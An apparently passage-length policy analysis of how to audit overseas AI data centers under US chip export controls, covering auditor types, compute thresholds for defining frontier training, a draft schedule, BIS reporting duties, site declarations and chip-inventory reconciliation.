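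Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. An auditor who inspected only a declared data center in Bergen would likewise learn nothing about an undeclared cluster nearby.

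Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a reactor should have produced, so they can tell that something is wrong if some is missing. Counting chips provides no similar check on how they were used. An inspector who finds all 16,000 chips in their racks in June cannot tell from the count whether they were used to train a forbidden model in May or sat idle. The evidence is in logs, power records and the model itself, most of which the operator or its tenant holds and could alter.

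Model weights also differ from plutonium in that a thief can copy them without leaving anything missing from the store. Nuclear suppliers wanted to rule out explosives, wherever they came from. The proposal would allow frontier training at approved sites, so an auditor would have to distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one partly by where it takes place.

### Government auditors

The October 2024 program reserved on-site reviews for US officials. They don't depend on operators for business, and BIS can withdraw the authorization of an operator that refuses them entry. The officials can also see intelligence that no private firm would get. An operator may still prefer them to commercial auditors, who might also work for its competitors.

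BIS has few people to send. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, counts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across millions of controlled items, and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, describes a Commerce Department audit that found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, says such findings often lead agencies to tighten enforcement. Tighter enforcement may bring more visits, but it would not give BIS people who can examine an AI model.

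The host country's officials could do some of the auditing, as they already do in the meat trade. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Approved auditor information*, private auditors may inspect many food exporters, but only the department's own employees may audit businesses that prepare or store meat for the United States. This gives American buyers government inspection without American inspectors, and Australia has a good reason to be strict because it could lose the market. A Norwegian or Malaysian agency might be strict about data centers for a similar reason, if it believed that the United States would stop chip exports over lax audits.

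Government auditors are rarely liable for what they miss. An operator that deceives them may face penalties, but when the auditors do their job badly, the usual result is a critical report like the one Salehi describes.

### Accredited private auditors

Private auditors can be accountable to a government without working for it. The FedRAMP assessors in the 2025 standards are one example. BIS's January policy for China, in the Federal Register (2026), already requires a private laboratory to review every shipment of chips. Another Commerce Department agency, the National Technical Information Service (NTIS), goes further. Its regulation *Audits* requires anyone certified to use a restricted federal file of death records to agree to audits. NTIS may send an accredited private body to carry them out, with or without advance notice.

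Onni Aarne and Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want to use the same approach for chips. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an export auditor accredited by BIS. BIS would also approve the auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that failed to carry it out. It could make the audit a license condition, or offer a license exception to importers who accept an auditor. The exception would give importers something in return for admitting outsiders, much as the validated end user program did.

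They estimate that adequate monitoring would take about 70 inspections a month for every million chips and cost at most about $2.5 million a year. That is roughly $3,000 a visit and around 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. At the average rate, the Bergen site would have about 13 visits a year, costing $40,000 in total, which is trivial compared with the price of 16,000 B200s.

The $3,000 covers only a visit and a check of the hardware. The proposal is meant to detect diversion, so auditors would mainly confirm who has the AI chips and that the chips have not moved to an illegal location. Examining the Dutch company's model would take specialists much longer, so the $3,000 figure should not be used to estimate the cost of that work.

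Auditors may not be independent, because the importer chooses and pays them. An auditor with a reputation for finding problems may attract fewer clients. Aarne and Grunewald rely on accreditation and penalties to keep auditors independent. A penalty for departing from the plan discourages laziness but is less effective against leniency, since an auditor can make every promised visit and still resolve every doubt in the client's favor. BIS could assign the auditors, collect the fees itself, and repeat a sample of the inspections with its own staff.

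The proposal also names a wide range of possible applicants, including large accounting firms, the inspection companies that certify products and cargo, and manufacturers. A chip maker knows its own hardware best, but it would be auditing the customers it depends on for revenue. The Australian rules for food bar direct employees of export businesses from acting as auditors, to avoid a conflict of interest. A similar rule for chips should probably bar suppliers from certifying their own buyers, although they could still provide technical help.

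Auditors will need skill as well as independence, because inexperienced ones could easily miss deliberate deception. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men passed off non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, as servers they had already shipped illegally to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

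The auditor's access would come from the license or the contract, since a private firm has no power of its own to enter a building. If the operator refuses, the auditor can only report the refusal, and BIS has to act on it.

The operator would remain liable under the EAR for any violation, but the auditor's liability is unsettled. An auditor that lied to BIS would probably lose its accreditation and might be prosecuted. One that made an honest mistake might owe little to anyone except its client, because people harmed by a stolen or badly tested model would have no contract with it. Making auditors fully liable for such harm might be no better, because few insurers would cover it and few firms would then apply for accreditation. A compromise would be to hold auditors liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fee.

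Avellar and Grunewald point out that the accreditation system does not exist yet. Aarne and Grunewald think a team of three at BIS could set it up in two to five months, and that six to fourteen people could run it. They call these estimates highly uncertain.

### Evaluators chosen by the developer

Government inspectors and export auditors would struggle to assess the model in Bergen. Specialist evaluators are better placed to do so if the developer lets them use the model, see its training records and question the staff. The developer usually chooses these evaluators, as it could under the White House Accord.

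The developer sets the terms on which these evaluators get deep access. The contract may determine which version of the model they test, for how long, and whether they can publish what they find. The developer can also replace them the next year, so even evaluators who work for free need to stay on good terms with it. A model audit in Schedule 2 would be worth relying on only if it guaranteed the evaluator a minimum of time and access, and the right to report a failure directly to the agency that enforces the undertaking.

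Operators are also beginning to design their own checks. Avellar and Grunewald mention an assurance framework that G42 is developing to make the end use of compute more transparent. If G42 writes the standard and chooses who applies it, outsiders will have the same reasons for doubt.

An evaluator chosen by the developer also sees only the models it is shown. The Dutch company could submit a well-tested model and train another at a different site. Other audits can help with this problem. An inventory audit establishes how many chips there are, and an audit of the operator's allocation and billing records can establish which tenants had enough of them, for long enough, to train a large model. The model evaluators would then have a list of runs to ask about that did not come from the developer.

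## Defining frontier training as a restricted use

The clause drafted earlier bars an operator from using its chips for "a training run above the threshold in Schedule 1" unless the site is audited. Schedule 1, which is still blank, must define a training run and set the threshold size in terms that let the operator near Bergen tell whether a job is restricted before it starts.

Operators may soon collect promises about model training anyway. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note on the November rule, advises them to obtain "use-case representations, including model-training uses" from customers. Without a definition of frontier training, nearly every AI company would have to report that it trains models, since fine-tuning a small chatbot on eight chips for an afternoon is also training.

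### Thresholds already in writing

The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. BIS treated the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The law firm put 10^26 at roughly double the number used for the most advanced models of January 2025. The rule controlled the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, including the weights of closed models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR.

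That rule also contained the closest precedent for a promise about frontier training. Companies in partner countries could receive covered chips without a license if they signed a certificate, whose text is archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The buyer agreed not to rent the chips to companies based outside the partner countries for training models above the 10^26 line, unless BIS gave permission. The certificate therefore treated training a defined class of model as a restricted use. But it restricted whom the buyer could train for and not where, so a partner-country developer could sign it and train in any building.

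The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, which limits speed but not running time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes far stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. They describe their numbers as guesses. They want to stop frontier training, while the proposal examined here would allow it at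 audited sites, but both need to define it.

### What 758 H100s can train

On the earlier assumption that chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, the 758 H100s that make up 12 million TPP would together perform:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

Dividing 10^26 by this rate gives about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.6 years. The table applies the same assumptions to other groups of chips.

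| Group of chips | Origin of the figure | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Largest unmonitored group in the draft agreement | 4.9 × 10^22 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 758 H100s | November 2026 rule | 2.3 × 10^24 | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 1,700 H100s | Yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule | 5.2 × 10^24 | 17 days | 4.7 years |
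| 32,500 H100s | Illustrative frontier run | 10^26 | 22 hours | 90 days |

A Chinese company that stayed just below the US threshold would wear out its chips before it finished a training run of 10^26 operations. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls the threshold "a very small cluster". Its estimates count computing power as usable for frontier training only in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Even a cluster of 2,000 H100s would need four years to finish a run of 10^26 operations.

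The US number therefore limits how much computing power of any kind restricted-country companies can rent, rather than marking where frontier training begins. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions only training in one part of its summary, but its fuller explanation refers to "training or running" advanced models. ChinaTalk notes that the threshold also applies to large inference services, which run finished models to answer requests. A low number makes sense for this purpose because each unlinked site gets its own allowance. If the allowance were generous, a company could collect a great deal of computing power by renting at many sites.

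The threshold still allows developers to train some capable models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. With 758 H100s, a developer could reach the first total in about five months and the second in a little over six.

### What each kind of definition gets wrong

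| Basis of the definition | A case it wrongly catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations, at 10^26 | A self-driving system trained on an enormous quantity of video | DeepSeek-R1, at one twenty-fifth of the threshold |
| Size of cluster, at 758 H100s | 5,000 H100s that only answer customers' questions | A run on 700 H100s that lasts a year |
| Capability | A small tool that finds flaws in its owner's software | A model whose dangerous abilities did not show up in tests |
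| Developer | A leading laboratory training a spelling corrector | A new company's first very large run |

Total operations is a very practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For a language model, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Two process the token, and four work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. For cases like the self-driving system, Scher and colleagues would let their agreement's technical body grant exemptions.

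The count also depends on number format, since a developer could halve its total by counting two 8-bit operations as one. Scher and colleagues prevent this by using the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A cloud operator normally can't see how many parameters a tenant's model has, but it knows how many chips the tenant used and for how long. This puts an upper limit on how much computation the tenant could have done. Even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations would take 14 million H100-hours, so a tenant that used fewer did not complete a training run of that size on the operator's chips.

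A definition based on capability would come closest to what people worry about, and Scher and colleagues would prefer one. They reject it because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which an inspector could not test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the operations limit without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

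The withdrawn US control did contain a kind of capability test. As Perkins Coie explain, it exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This was reasonable for export controls, since there is little point in guarding weights that are less useful than ones anyone can download. In a rule about audited sites, the same exemption would defeat the purpose, because if a company published a very powerful model, its competitors could train equally powerful ones without an audit.

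A definition based on the developer is the easiest to apply, and section 744.24 already uses one based on nationality. But it works badly by itself because it ignores what is being trained. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but it would be a poor guide to which training runs need an audited site, because a start-up can spend a billion dollars of investors' money before it earns anything.

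### How a fixed number ages

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less computation each year. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2027 and 1.2 × 10^24 in January 2029. The 758 H100s would need 10.6 years to perform the 2025 computation, 14 months for the 2027 computation and about seven weeks for the 2029 computation.

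The true rate is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B show that by 2025 developers could get near the frontier with at most a twentieth of 10^26 operations, but two models do not establish a yearly rate. In November 2026, ChinaTalk expected the gap between American and Chinese models to be narrower than the gap in computing power, partly because followers can learn from the leaders' models. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another jump of that size could make a threshold obsolete with little warning.

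As developers' budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold gradually covers ordinary commercial models, while also missing dangerous models trained with less compute. An agency could cut the threshold to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, but after three years many universities would need audits. Performing 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s, and after three such cuts, about 120 would be enough to reach the threshold in the same time.

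Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would have to restrict research on algorithms too, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. An end-use undertaking cannot do this, because a chip buyer's promise does not stop other people from publishing better methods. An undertaking could confine the largest training runs of the day to audited sites, but it could not keep a particular level of capability there for long.

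### Where training and running overlap

A rule that confines frontier training to audited sites has to distinguish training from inference, but modern methods mix the two. A rule meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies can avoid this problem by treating both alike.

Reinforcement learning is the most important case. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77 percent, and the chips doing it do much the same work as chips that serve a chatbot.

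The two activities can also take place in different buildings. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors' computers generated the answers, while a central group of chips updated the model. A definition limited to places where parameters change would cover only the central group. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and explicitly include reinforcement learning, so generating the answers would probably count as part of the training run wherever it took place.

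Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates ten trillion tokens, and a new model with 100 billion parameters trains on them once. If both models use all their parameters for every token, generating the text takes 2 × 10^25 operations and training on it takes 6 × 10^24. With a threshold of 10^25, the run is restricted only if the count includes generating the text. The draft agreement lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models but doesn't mention it in the definition of a training run.

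Fine-tuning complicates the definition because the developer starts from a model someone else trained. Under the withdrawn US control, a closed model built on an open-weight one was exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. If the open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could add another 10^26, as much as the entire illustrative frontier run, and still be exempt.

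Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training, and they apply it to any model that existed before the agreement. Their cap on unmonitored chips is less effective at enforcing this limit than the main limit of 10^24, because sixteen H100s could reach 10^23 operations in six months but would need five years to reach 10^24.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers, adds very little to any count of operations. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them with a model of 32 billion parameters would take about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. That is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in the draft agreement, and 16 H100s could do it in a day and a half. Counting the stronger model's training operations as well would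 solve this problem, but it would also restrict every hobbyist who trains a model on a leading chatbot's answers.

### One run at several sites

Developers have begun to train across distant data centers. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin over a dedicated network so that both could work on the same training job. Other methods need much less bandwidth, because each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results.

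The November 2026 rule counts linked data centers together. Scher and colleagues use a broader test. Chips form one group if they are in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition also covers chips linked by slower connections.

They also limit an unmonitored group to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, to make hidden distributed training harder. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a group of that size can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. A hundred such groups could still reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. Under the third condition, the hundred groups would count as one and would have to be in monitored facilities.

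All these tests describe hardware, and an operator may not know that a customer is combining its chips with another operator's. Schedule 1 should therefore define the training run by the model it produces and make the developer responsible for adding up the parts of the run. The developer would have to sign the undertaking along with the operator.

### A draft of Schedule 1

> 1. A "training run" is all computation that changes a model's parameters, and all computation that generates or selects data for that purpose. It is one run wherever its parts take place and whoever operates the chips.
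> 2. A training run is restricted if (a) the model will have received more than 10^25 operations in total, including those of any model it started from, and (b) the Developer and its affiliates will have contributed more than 10^24 of those operations, in one run or several.
> 3. The number of operations is the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.
> 4. The count excludes (a) the earlier training of a separate model that only supplies data and (b) answers first generated to serve customers.
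> 5. Every site that holds the model's weights during a restricted run must have a current audit certificate.
> 6. The Developer shall give the Operator a written calculation of the planned total before using more than 140,000 H100-hours, or the equivalent in TPP, in any twelve months.
> 7. The Agency shall review these figures every year and may change them on 90 days' notice. A change does not affect a run already under way.

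The 10^25 figure is roughly the old US threshold adjusted for two years of threefold annual improvement. The second condition in term 2 exempts a company that makes small adjustments to a very large open model. Term 5 requires audits of sites that generate answers for reinforcement learning, because they hold a copy of the model, but not of a separate company that sells synthetic text. The 140,000 chip-hours in term 6 is the minimum H100s would need to perform 10^24 8-bit operations, equivalent to running about 65 chips for 90 days.

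The draft leaves several matters open:

- **Capable models below the line.** DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would both be unrestricted, as would nearly all distillation.
- **Relays.** Unaffiliated companies could pass a model from one to the next, each adding slightly less than 10^24 operations.
- **Unknown totals.** A developer that starts from another company's model, or buys text written by one, may have to estimate operations that the other company keeps secret.
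- **Customer data.** A developer could give away a chatbot mainly to collect answers for training, and term 4 would exclude them from the count.
- **Number formats.** Newer chips that train in 4-bit numbers could reach 10^24 operations in half the time that term 6 assumes.
- **Narrow systems.** The draft has no exemption for self-driving or medical models, and somebody would have to decide which ones deserve it.
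- **Identity of a model.** Developers can merge two models or copy parts of one into another, and the draft does not settle when the result is a new model with a new count.

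## What operators and suppliers would have to report

The draft schedule requires the developer to tell the operator how large a planned training run will be. No current export rule requires either of them to report that figure to a government. Suppliers of AI chips must report to BIS, and have had to report more since November 2026, but almost all of what they report concerns chip sales.

### Reports due under the November 2026 rule

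The main new reporting requirement is a condition of a license exemption. A supplier can ship covered chips to a US-headquartered company's data center in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without the license now otherwise required for those destinations, provided it reports the shipments to BIS every month under new section 743.10. According to National Law Review, the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the ultimate destination, any additional end users, the classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date.

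The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that shipped on Monday 30 November 2026 had one day to file. A supplier that misses the deadline may lose the exemption, which would mean it shipped without a required license.

Law firms' summaries could leave a reader unsure who has to file. Katten assigns the duty to the US-headquartered recipients in one line of its summary, but to the exporter in the body of the same article. Morrison Foerster assigns it to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, so a recipient would file only if it passed the chips on to another exempt company.

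A supplier relying on the exception for recommender systems must also report, using an online form according to Holland & Knight. Katten says the report must cover the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the supplier carried out. But BIS's explanation of the rule seems to contradict the exception, because Katten notes a passage that lets operators continue serving recommender systems for 90 days, after which they need a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

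Suppliers keep the KYC information they collect from data centers and give it to BIS only on request, so BIS will see most of these files only when it already has a reason to ask for them.

| Information for BIS | Who provides it | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| License application | Applicant | Before shipment | Purchase order and total TPP |
| Section 743.10 report | Supplier | Monthly | Parties, destination, product and quantity |
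| Recommender report | Supplier | To use the exception | Customer, aggregate TPP and checks |
| KYC records | Supplier, using the operator's information | On request | Customers' ownership and control |
| Foundry report | Chip manufacturer | Quarterly | Designer, product, quantity and KYC form |

The contents of the license application come from the regulations as of August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces online. BIS would generally limit a license to the quantity on the purchase order, so an applicant with an order for 2,000 chips could not ask for 10,000. The foundry reports began in 2025 and are meant to cover less established chip designers. A foundry can leave out designers that BIS has already approved, such as Nvidia.

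Operators will have to collect much more than any of these reports contain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises them to find a reliable way to measure the TPP they provide across all their customers and to document the method. A careful operator will soon have a fairly complete record of who uses its chips, but it will have no general duty to share that record.

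### What BIS would still not know

Suppose an American cloud company receives 5,000 chips in Johor and moves 2,000 of them to another of its buildings near Kuala Lumpur. Neither the user nor the use has changed, so the company has no in-country transfer to report, and BIS would still have a record of only the original shipment.

General recordkeeping rules don't close this gap. Avellar and Grunewald found that the records companies must keep under section 762.2(a) of the EAR do not include inventory logs, and that BIS's figures show cumulative shipments rather than what is currently on a site. BIS amended the recordkeeping part of the EAR in November, after they wrote. The law firms' accounts of the new rule mention records of KYC checks but no duty to keep an inventory.

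An exporter must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officials can all read the filing. But most AI servers never pass through the United States. A server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia requires no such filing, although the monthly report now covers it if the recipient is an exempt American company.

National Law Review's list of the monthly report's contents doesn't include serial numbers either, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may know only how many AI chips were in a shipment. BIS has required serial numbers for other goods. *Special Reporting and Notification*, the part of the EAR on reports, requires an exporter that sends more than 100 thermal imaging cameras to certain friendly countries without an individual license to give the serial number of each camera that has one. For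 high-performance computers going to some destinations, the exporter must report the serial numbers, the end user's address and the waybill number, and sign a statement that the report is accurate.

Even a perfect record of shipments would not show how the chips were used. The monthly entry for 14,000 B200s would look the same whether the recipient used them to answer customers' questions or to train a frontier model.

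Host governments could supply some of the missing information. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, and 30 days' notice, before anyone exports American high-performance AI chips from the country or ships them through it. The rule covers chips leaving the country, so figures on imports and electricity use would also help. At 1.25 kilowatts each, 10,000 H200s need about 12.5 megawatts when busy. If a site had imported that many and never drew more than 6 megawatts, officials would want to know where the rest were. A national total for electricity use would be much less useful, because 12.5 megawatts would be hard to notice in the consumption of all Malaysia's data centers.

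### Three earlier designs

BIS's data center program, which the November rule abolished, came closest to requiring reports of what was on a site. Approved companies had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Those reports were frequent enough to track the movement of hardware, but a developer could have started and finished a 90-day training run between two of them.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report some training runs by foreign customers. The companies would also have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. If a provider learned that a foreign customer's rental could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish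 dates, the chip type and the customer's measures to protect the weights.

A regime for audited sites would need nearly all of these facts. The proposal also covered foreign customers who rented chips inside the United States, where export rules do not apply to the rental. But reporting depended on the customer's nationality, so an American company could have trained the same model in the same building without any report. The department also left the technical definition of a reportable model for later, so a provider could not have told from the proposal alone which training runs it had to report.

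In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring American companies to notify it each quarter if they planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or a computing cluster above a certain size, within the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about topics such as security, ownership of the weights and safety test results, which the companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

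A cluster was reportable if it reached 10^20 operations a second and had network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The illustrative frontier run needs only 32,500, so it could have used a cluster too small to report, although the run itself would have been reportable if it went even slightly over 10^26 operations. It was sensible to have both tests, since a test based only on planned runs would miss sites that could do one at short notice.

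The September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which allowed the government to survey American industry for national defense, so it could have applied without an export or a foreign customer. This makes it the better model for domestic sites, though it would only have required companies to answer questions and would not have restricted where they trained.

In January 2025, before either proposal had become a final rule, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for both sets of training reports. The regular reports described in the proposals never began, though some reporting had already taken place under the order. In January 2024 the White House announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to the Commerce Department, and BIS ran a pilot survey later that year.

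### A declaration for an audited site

An audited-sites regime would have to link hardware records, which BIS partly has, to training records, which no current rule requires. The invented example below is for the Bergen data center described earlier, which has 16,000 B200s.

| Part | Example entry | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,000 B200s, with the serial number and rack of each | Operator | Every quarter |
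| Site | Address, owner and a 35-megawatt grid connection | Operator | At the start, then if it changes |
| Network links | One 10-gigabit line to a site in Stavanger, for backups | Operator | Before a new link opens |
| Customers | Dutch developer, up to 14,000 chips; nine others, 1,600 in total; 400 spare | Operator | Every quarter |
| Planned large runs | 10^26 operations on 14,000 chips, for 90 days from 1 March, at no other site | Developer | 30 days before the start |
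| Changes | 24 chips replaced under warranty; one customer bought by another company | Operator or developer | Within ten days |

The chip list would be easy to produce. Manufacturers already number their chips or the boards that carry them, and operators use the numbers to claim repairs under warranty. The supplier should send the agency the same numbers when it ships the chips, so that the agency has a second list to compare with the operator's.

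The operator should report each customer's total chip-hours and the largest number of chips it used at once. A tenant that uses 14,000 chips for nine days and one that uses 1,400 for 90 days both take up 8.75 percent of the Bergen site's capacity over the quarter, but the first pattern looks much more like part of a frontier run. Small customers could appear as a group, as the nine do here, to keep the form short and protect people who are of no interest to the agency.

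Planned runs have to be reported before they start. The illustrative run takes 90 days, so a report at the end of the quarter might reach the agency after the model was finished. Thirty days' notice would give an auditor time to check that the site's certificate was current. Developers often change their plans, sometimes in the middle of a run, so the form should accept an estimate with a range and require a correction only if the total rises by, say, 25 percent or the run moves to another site.

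For a run split across several sites, the developer would also need to get a reference number from the agency, and every operator would report its chip-hours under that number. The illustrative run of 10^26 operations takes about 30 million B200-hours. If three operators together reported 60 million for a run that the developer had declared at that size, either the chips had been used very inefficiently or the declaration was too low. No single operator could have noticed the discrepancy from its own chip-hours.

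The full declaration would be burdensome for small sites, so the agency would probably exempt them from it. If sites with fewer than 500 H100s were exempt, a developer would need more than 65 of them to secretly assemble the 32,500 chips for the illustrative run. That risk seems acceptable today, but it would grow as developers learn to train with less computation. Suppliers should still report the serial numbers of chips going to exempt sites, because otherwise a smuggler could get chips unreported by inventing 20 small customers.

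Someone must also be able to compare the lists. Under the rules of March 2026, post-shipment reports on high-performance computers still had to reach BIS by courier, which would be impractical for 16,000 serial numbers every quarter. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform that would review companies' export documents automatically. They call BIS's technology outdated and its budget small, and doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. Computers can compare serial numbers easily, so BIS should probably build that function first.

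### Finding 400 missing chips

The agency could use those lists to draw up a chip balance, much as a warehouse checks its stock. In an invented example, suppliers have reported shipping 10,000 H100s to operators in one country.

| Status | H100s | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 10,000 | Suppliers' reports |
| Installed | 9,100 | Operators' declarations |
| Retired | 300 | Records of destruction |
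| In transit | 200 | Waybills |
| Missing | 400 | None |

The last line is what remains:

10,000 − 9,100 − 300 − 200 = 400

At 15,832 TPP each, the missing chips total about 6.3 million TPP, a little over half the threshold in the remote-access rule. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take about 20 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but only 73 days to perform 10^24. Under the draft schedule, a contribution of 10^24 operations by the developer itself helps make a run restricted.

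At present, BIS might know the top figure but would have no regular source for the others. It therefore could not tell a country where every chip was in its rack from one where a tenth of the chips had gone to Shenzhen.

Four hundred chips could be missing for reasons other than smuggling. Some may be in a storeroom as spares, and others may have gone back to the manufacturer after their replacements arrived. A supplier may have reported one shipment twice. The agency would send the operators a list of the missing serial numbers and give them perhaps two weeks to account for the chips. If 350 turned up in a warehouse, the agency could concentrate on the other 50.

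Without serial numbers, the agency would not know which chips to ask about. It could also fail to notice that two operators had counted the same chips. Suppose 150 serial numbers each appear in two operators' declarations, so that the 9,100 chips declared as installed are only 8,950 different chips. The number missing then rises from 400 to 550, or 8.7 million TPP. One of the operators has either made a mistake or used the other's serial numbers to hide missing chips.

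Operators could hide chips by reporting them as in transit or retired. A chip should not be in transit for long, so any of the 200 still in transit next quarter should move to the missing line. "Retired" should mean that the operator has destroyed the chip and can prove it. A chip sold second-hand is still in use and belongs in the buyer's declaration.

The agency would have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. The limit should be a number of chips, or an aggregate TPP, for the whole country or company. A percentage would be dangerous because the number of chips that could go missing would grow with the total. Losing track of 4 percent of 10,000 chips is mostly a bookkeeping problem, but 4 percent of a million H100s is 40,000, which is more than the illustrative frontier run requires.

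A balance of zero could still be based on false declarations, so inspectors have to test the declarations separately. It would also omit chips that no supplier reported, including those from a manufacturer outside the system.

### Who may see the declarations

A full set of declarations would be very valuable to a competitor. The entry for Bergen shows roughly when the Dutch company's next model will be ready and how much the company is spending. The entry would also interest thieves, because it shows which building will hold the weights.

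American law already protects much of the information that exporters send to BIS. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the government generally withholds license applications and related information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Export filings are also confidential, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that private auditors would need a secure way to see the relevant ones. The September 2024 proposal would have relied on a confidentiality provision in the Defense Production Act. Congress or BIS would need to extend such protection explicitly to declarations about training, particularly those from domestic sites that never apply for a license.

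Secrecy from the public does not settle what each party may see. The contract drafted earlier sends the operator's reports to the supplier as well as the auditor. That now looks like a mistake for anything beyond the chip list. A chip maker that also rents out computing power, or invests in AI developers, could learn a rival's plans from its customers' declarations. It would be better to divide the information:

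- The supplier sees the serial numbers of the chips it sold and whether the site's certificate is current.
- The operator sees its own site's records and each tenant's reference number, but not what the tenant is doing elsewhere.
- The auditor sees everything about the site it is auditing, for as long as the audit lasts.
- The agency sees all the declarations, with a log of which officials opened them.

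The developer could keep some details to itself. It could write out its full training plan, add a long random number and send the agency only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole document. Nobody could work out the plan from the string. If an auditor later asked for the document, the agency could recalculate the string to check that the developer hadn't changed anything. But the agency can't add up numbers it hasn't seen, so the developer would still have to disclose the total operations, the dates and the sites.

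Public reporting could follow the procedure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses for comments on its rules. Under that procedure, a company that submits confidential business information must mark the sensitive portion, cite the specific legal authority for withholding it, and file a second version that anyone may read. A public version of the Bergen declaration might give the country, the approximate number of chips, the date of the last audit and whether the site passed. Customers and neighbors could use this information, and competitors would learn little from it.

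American guarantees may do little to reassure foreign operators. A Malaysian company, for example, would be giving its customer list to a government that also promotes American cloud companies. The Malaysian authorities could instead hold the list and send BIS the chip numbers, the totals and any entry that needed explaining. BIS would then depend on how carefully Malaysia checked the names.

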